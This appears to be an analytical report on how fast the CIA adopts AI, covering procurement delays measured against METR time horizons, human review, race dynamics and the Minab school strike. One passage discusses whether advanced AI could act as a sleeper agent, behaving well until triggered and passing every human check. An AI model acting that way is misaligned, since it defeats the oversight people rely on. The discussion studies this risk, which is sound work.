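The effect of a slow purchase depends on how fast the technology improves in the meantime. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this improvement using a "time horizon". It gives the same tasks to people and AI models, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows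 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026.

Dividing the length of a purchase by four months gives the number of doublings that it spans. A 24-month purchase spans six doublings and a six-month one spans one and a half. Each doubling multiplies the one before, so the difference in the final result is much larger than the difference in waiting time:

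| Wait for a new tool | Doublings | Growth in the length of task AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | about 3 times |
| 15 months (6 to buy, 9 to assess) | 3.75 | about 13 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 33 months (24 to buy, 9 to assess) | 8.25 | about 300 times |

Suppose the CIA orders a model that can complete one-hour tasks half the time. If the order takes six months, the best models will by then manage tasks of about three hours as reliably. If it takes 24 months, they will manage tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days, and the CIA's model will be far behind. It therefore matters that Ratcliffe left unclear whether the six months includes the security assessment. The length of task the best models can manage would grow about threefold before delivery if it does, and 13-fold if the assessment comes on top.

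The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Even with a 10% change, a 24-month purchase would span about 5.5 to 6.7 doublings. The time horizons were less certain. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. The projection also assumes that progress continues at the same rate for two years or more, which nobody can know.

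A larger problem is that METR's tasks differ from the CIA's. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Assessing a foreign leader's intentions seems closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so the estimate probably applies better to the CIA's cyber operations than to its political analysis.

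A 50% success rate is also a low standard for intelligence work. METR (2026) warned that a time horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when reliability is critical or the results are hard to check, so a time horizon 64 times longer does not make an analyst's tool 64 times more useful.

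The example also assumes that the CIA receives the model it first ordered. If the contract lets a supplier substitute its latest model, a slow purchase leaves the agency without the tool for two years, but the tool is current when it arrives. Raman's shared platform could help, since replacing one model on an existing system should be easier than buying a new system each time. But if the security rules require another nine-month assessment for every new model, the platform removes only part of the delay.

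### AI co-workers and a new organisation

Ellis's speech in April 2026 gave the clearest public account of how the CIA plans to use AI. He said that AI "co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analysis platforms within a couple of years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, and compare drafts with the CIA's analytic standards. They would also sort incoming material and point out trends for analysts to review. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents. The plan for co-workers is close to what Raman calls commoditisation, because the AI would be inside software that analysts already use.

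Ellis also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as having had no human involvement. The published accounts don't include its subject or whether anyone acted on it, so they show that the CIA was willing to try the method but don't establish that the result was good. The number of projects is also limited evidence, because some may not have produced anything useful. Politico, in a story reposted by the blog Simple News Channel, wrote that the agency had "tested" 300 projects.

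The reorganisation that Ratcliffe described in June is meant to support wider use of such tools. The new Directorate of Mission Systems replaced the digital innovation directorate, but did not take on its offensive cyber operations or open-source intelligence work. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the Center for Cyber Intelligence took over the offensive work and became a mission centre, which gives it higher standing in the agency. Ratcliffe also announced an effort to standardise data across the CIA. This may matter as much as buying better models, because an AI assistant can search only the records it can access and read. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact.

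Faster buying will not help if the agency cannot use a supplier's products. Earlier in 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company refused to ease limits on their use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and wanted a wider range of suppliers. That would keep the agency from depending on one company. But Anthropic makes some of the strongest models, so excluding it could deprive the CIA of some of the capability that faster purchases are supposed to provide.

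In Politico's paraphrase, Ellis presented adopting AI as a response to the White House's push for federal agencies to take up the technology quickly, and also said it was critical to keep an edge on China. The White House's push also formed part of the context when Raman announced the fourth pillar. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Building Blocks*, the programme for that workshop, introduced her session with new presidential directives on AI. Ellis's two reasons overlap if the White House is worried about China, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. But an agency can move early without a foreign rival. The General Services Administration, which also had a speaker at the workshop, manages federal buildings and purchasing and has no foreign competitor, yet its early adoption of AI helped prepare the way for the rest of the government.

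## How much risk does Raman accept, and does the competition justify more?

Adopting AI faster leaves the CIA less time to find the technology's faults, so the case for speed depends on how many faults the agency can tolerate. Raman came closest to addressing this at Vanderbilt in April 2025, when she said the agency should move "as aggressively and assertively as possible, but also with care". The published accounts of her talks give no acceptable error rate or list of uses she would rule out, so the best guide to her risk tolerance is what she means by care.

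### Human review and other safeguards

She mostly means human review. According to Vanderbilt University, Raman said the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop", which implies that it isn't always important. Two months later, at the Amazon summit in Washington, she gave a technical reason for review. A large language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually generates text partly at random. GovCIO Media & Research quotes her as calling a person's judgment at the end "critically important", especially when the AI is about to act, for example by blocking a network connection.

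An analyst has to ask a question more than once to see this variation. A model can also make the same mistake every time, so the analyst needs the original reports too. Juliane Gallina, then Raman's superior, said on the CIA's podcast in 2024 that the agency's analysts always show where their conclusions come from, and that AI tools have to let them trace new text back to its sources. Requiring traceable sources is stricter than requiring only a person's approval, because it gives that person something to check.

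Raman's network example shows how human review can slow the work. Security analysts have traditionally read through network data by hand to find and block suspicious addresses. She wanted AI to take over that work and leave them the high-level decisions. The agency would lose much of the speed it wanted if a person still had to approve every block. Without that approval, a faulty model could cut off legitimate traffic, but staff would probably notice and could quickly reverse the mistake. Mistakenly judging a foreign source trustworthy is much harder to notice or reverse. Raman wants a person "at the crucial step", which allows for less review where mistakes are easier to notice and reverse, but she has not said publicly which steps in intelligence work are crucial.

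On the podcast, she also listed data security, ethics, law and technical guardrails as parts of governance, and said the agency should train models without bias. Some of the requirements came from outside the CIA, and she cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. She was still talking about law and intelligence standards at Vanderbilt three months later, so her commitment to being careful did not depend on that order.

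Gallina supported human-machine teams by citing chess, where she said a person working with AI beats either one alone. That was true for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner seems to add little. If the same happens in parts of intelligence work, the main reason for keeping a person involved will be accountability rather than accuracy.

Raman strongly emphasizes accountability. In FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025), she says "it's really the humans who are taking on the risk", and that people decide how much oversight to apply and whether to intervene. This establishes who is responsible but not how much risk is acceptable. The person who sets the level of oversight may also be under pressure to deliver quickly.

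### Are privacy rules a handicap?

When Raman called America's attention to ethics, privacy and civil liberties a "superpower" in 2024, she was combining safeguards that have quite different effects.

Testing for bias makes a tool more reliable. If a model translates one dialect badly, for example, analysts may miss a threat from the people who speak it. Openness to unwelcome facts helps too. In Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, described an exercise in which his students gave policy memos on a South China Sea crisis to an American and a Chinese model and asked each how China would respond. The answers were very different. Kahl did not say which was more accurate, but he warned that a Chinese model might leave out a 2016 tribunal ruling against China's maritime claims, which is the kind of fact an intelligence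 service needs. This example supports free expression, but it is not an argument for privacy law.

Ethical rules may also help the CIA find suppliers. Gallina hoped they would appeal to people who had been apprehensive about building technology for the agency. The CIA depends on outside companies, so this is a benefit as long as those companies believe the rules are binding.

Privacy rules protect people, which is a good reason to have them, but they can also keep an agency's model from finding patterns in records about Americans that the agency can't legally search. This loss is probably smaller for the CIA than for a domestic agency, since most of the CIA's targets are foreigners abroad. Similarly, the data China collects on its own population probably helps it catch foreign spies more than it helps it spy on the United States.

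Raman acknowledged at the Amazon summit that legal checks also take time. She said an AI agent might draw on several databases, and the CIA would have to make sure it was allowed to use them. "That's huge," she said. Her remarks support a narrower claim than "superpower" suggests. Some safeguards improve the tools, while others slow the agency down for reasons unrelated to performance.

### Agents and general intelligence

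At the same event, Raman chose AI agents as the trend that excited her most. She suggested modest uses for them: helping to staff a help desk, or filling in forms that a person would check before submitting. FedScoop noted that she did not connect agents to the agency's missions. Even for office work, she worried about "drift", in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles the data it was trained on. She also thought agents were probably "a little bit of a bigger black box", meaning it is harder to explain how they reach a result.

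She had said more at Vanderbilt, where she imagined AI assistants helping analysts go through reports from thousands of sources. The Washington Times presented this as a forecast that agents would be heavily involved in espionage, but in the remarks it quoted she said "assistants", and an assistant that sorts reports need not act on its own. The deputy director's 2026 prediction that officers would manage teams of agents therefore seems to go further than anything Raman has said in public.

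Raman was less certain about artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. She said it was "still unclear when it's going to hit" and what it would mean for national security. Padma Raghavan, Vanderbilt's vice provost for research, asked whether such AI could act like a sleeper agent, a spy who lives an ordinary life until called on. Raman replied, "We don't know," and called it a "known unknown."

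The reply was frank, but it shows a weakness in relying on human review. An AI that behaves well until something triggers it could pass every check a reviewer thinks to make. One sensible response would be to limit what agents can access and do, even after they have performed well for a long time. The published accounts include no such proposal from Raman.

### Ratcliffe's "smart risks"

The CIA's director, Ratcliffe, was blunter in June 2026, saying the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said it could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to emerging technology because none exists. He also complained of a culture that had too often put process ahead of speed.

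Ratcliffe and Raman both want the CIA to be aggressive, regard slow approval as a problem, and leave the final decisions to people. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". Raman has never asked for a risk-free approach. On the podcast she said the agency should keep innovating while it reduced the risks.

Raman and Ratcliffe differ in emphasis. Raman usually attaches a condition about law, privacy or human review when she calls for speed. Ratcliffe's prepared text does not mention law, privacy or ethics, and his main qualification is the word "smart", which he does not define. Their jobs may explain part of the difference, since Raman was responsible for AI governance and Ratcliffe was trying to attract technology companies. But staff who heard only his speech would reasonably conclude that the agency now tolerated more risk.

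The promise to correct course works best when mistakes can be noticed and reversed. Analysts may be able to catch and fix a bad summary by comparing it with the original. But if a leak exposes a foreign source, the agency may not learn of it until the source is in prison or dead.

### The race argument

Ratcliffe also relies more openly on the race argument, telling his audience that the CIA must master new technology better than its adversaries. The argument has three premises:

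1. AI gives an intelligence service a real advantage.
2. Rivals are adopting it fast.
3. Delay costs more than the errors that haste brings.

AI clearly saves labour and rivals clearly use it, but it is much less certain how AI affects judgment or how fast rivals are adopting it. The third premise matters most here, because someone could accept the other two and still insist on every security check.

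Anne Neuberger, a former White House official for cyber and emerging technology, makes the best case for urgency in *Spy vs. AI*, published in Foreign Affairs. In the early 1950s, she writes, the United States relied on old German reconnaissance photographs and could not see into closed Soviet airspace. It developed the U-2 spy plane within a few years, and U-2 flights later photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Neuberger thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to give policymakers faster and more relevant intelligence. She wants the United States to be the first to benefit from AI, to protect itself against enemies' use of it, and to use it in line with democratic laws and values.

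The U-2 is a good example of the harm that both delay and risk-taking can do. The Soviet Union shot one down in 1960 and captured the pilot, which wrecked a summit. The programme was probably still worth it, but it supplied photographs that the United States had no other good way to get, whereas many AI tools speed up work that analysts can already do. Neuberger's aims can also conflict, because making sure that a tool is lawful may delay its use. China is not competing to use AI democratically, so the aim of democratic use gives the CIA no reason to hurry.

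An invented example shows what the third premise requires. Suppose a nine-month security assessment would cut the chance of a serious leak from 10% to 4%. Skipping it gains nine months' use of the tool but raises the chance of a leak by six percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a leak would do less harm than 150 months of use would do good (9 divided by 0.06). If competition with China made each month's use 50% more valuable, the threshold would rise to 225 months of use at its original value. But a leak could also do more damage, because China could exploit what it learned.

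Competition therefore makes delay more harmful, and some errors too. It justifies more risk only where it increases the harm from delay more than the harm from errors. A mistake by an agent that fills in forms does so little harm that the CIA should probably move fast whether or not it is competing with China. For a tool that can read the identities of foreign sources, nine months of checking seems worth the delay.

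Rivalry itself may also lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity" between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

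A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It keeps cutting until the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they balance where

safety = μ / (e × n)

Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity and μ is the highest possible capability. When the formula gives 1 or more, teams take full precautions. A larger μ makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. With μ set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

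| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend on the simplifying assumptions, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size. More enmity makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in both of these cases. Information also adds to the danger, because a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety precautions. This is awkward for the CIA, since part of its job is to find out how good China's AI is. But that intelligence could also show that China is far behind, and in the model a large enough lead allows the leader to take full precautions.

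The model fits the CIA only partly. The agency mostly adopts other people's tools and doesn't build the most capable AI systems. Adoption has no point at which one side wins, since China's use of a tool does not stop the CIA from using it a month later. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, while a CIA mistake would mainly hurt the agency, its sources and the people it spies on. The agency therefore has a stronger reason to be careful with its own secrets than the model implies, but a weaker reason to protect outsiders harmed by its errors. There could still be pressure to cut back on checks because a rival may be doing so, and a large government customer that rewards speed could pass that pressure on to developers.

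Kahl similarly separates the race to adopt AI in security agencies from the race to build the best models, and he warns against a "race to the bottom." He doubts that either country will slow down, but he thinks America's lead in chips gives it time and that the race will go fast enough without anyone trying to speed it up.

Talk of a race may add to the pressure even when the facts don't justify it. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the narrative and a real race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. Some who promote the narrative also gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies pushing it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The competition may still be real, but these concerns are a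 reason to ask for evidence about Chinese adoption in particular before accepting the competition as grounds for dropping a check. The criticism applies less to Raman, who avoids the word "race" in her known remarks, than to Ratcliffe and Neuberger.

Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union object that secrecy weakens oversight of intelligence agencies. People generally cannot challenge a decision if they don't know that an AI system contributed to it, and outside researchers cannot test a classified tool for bias. Congress's intelligence committees and the CIA's inspector general can examine more, but the public has to trust that they do. This is a serious problem for Raman's position, because outsiders can check almost none of what she means by care.

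### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible.

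The case is relevant because US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and helps officers choose targets and weapons. The New York Times (2026) linked Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. It was not a CIA system. Futurism, citing the newspaper's reporting, described a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The haste came from a war with Iran, so the case is evidence about the risks of acting quickly, not about competition with China.

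The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises later American reporting on the investigation. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

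IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the review also cited cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline blames the software more than the reported findings do. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave the opposite account in March, based on its own sources. It said the military's AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had already identified. The two accounts could both be true if the school was put on the list because of old data and stayed there because people trusted Maven too much.

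How much speed contributed is less clear. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably chosen many of them in advance, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But a longer list takes more work to recheck, and the military reportedly had fewer people to do it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

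All of this is based on what officials told reporters. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), from a site hostile to the administration, cites a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterms.

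If the reported findings are right, slow adoption was also part of the problem, because connected databases could have shown the analysts' 2019 warning to the officers who set the coordinates. But having a human in the loop was not enough either, because some of the people who made the final decision thought the software had already checked the data.
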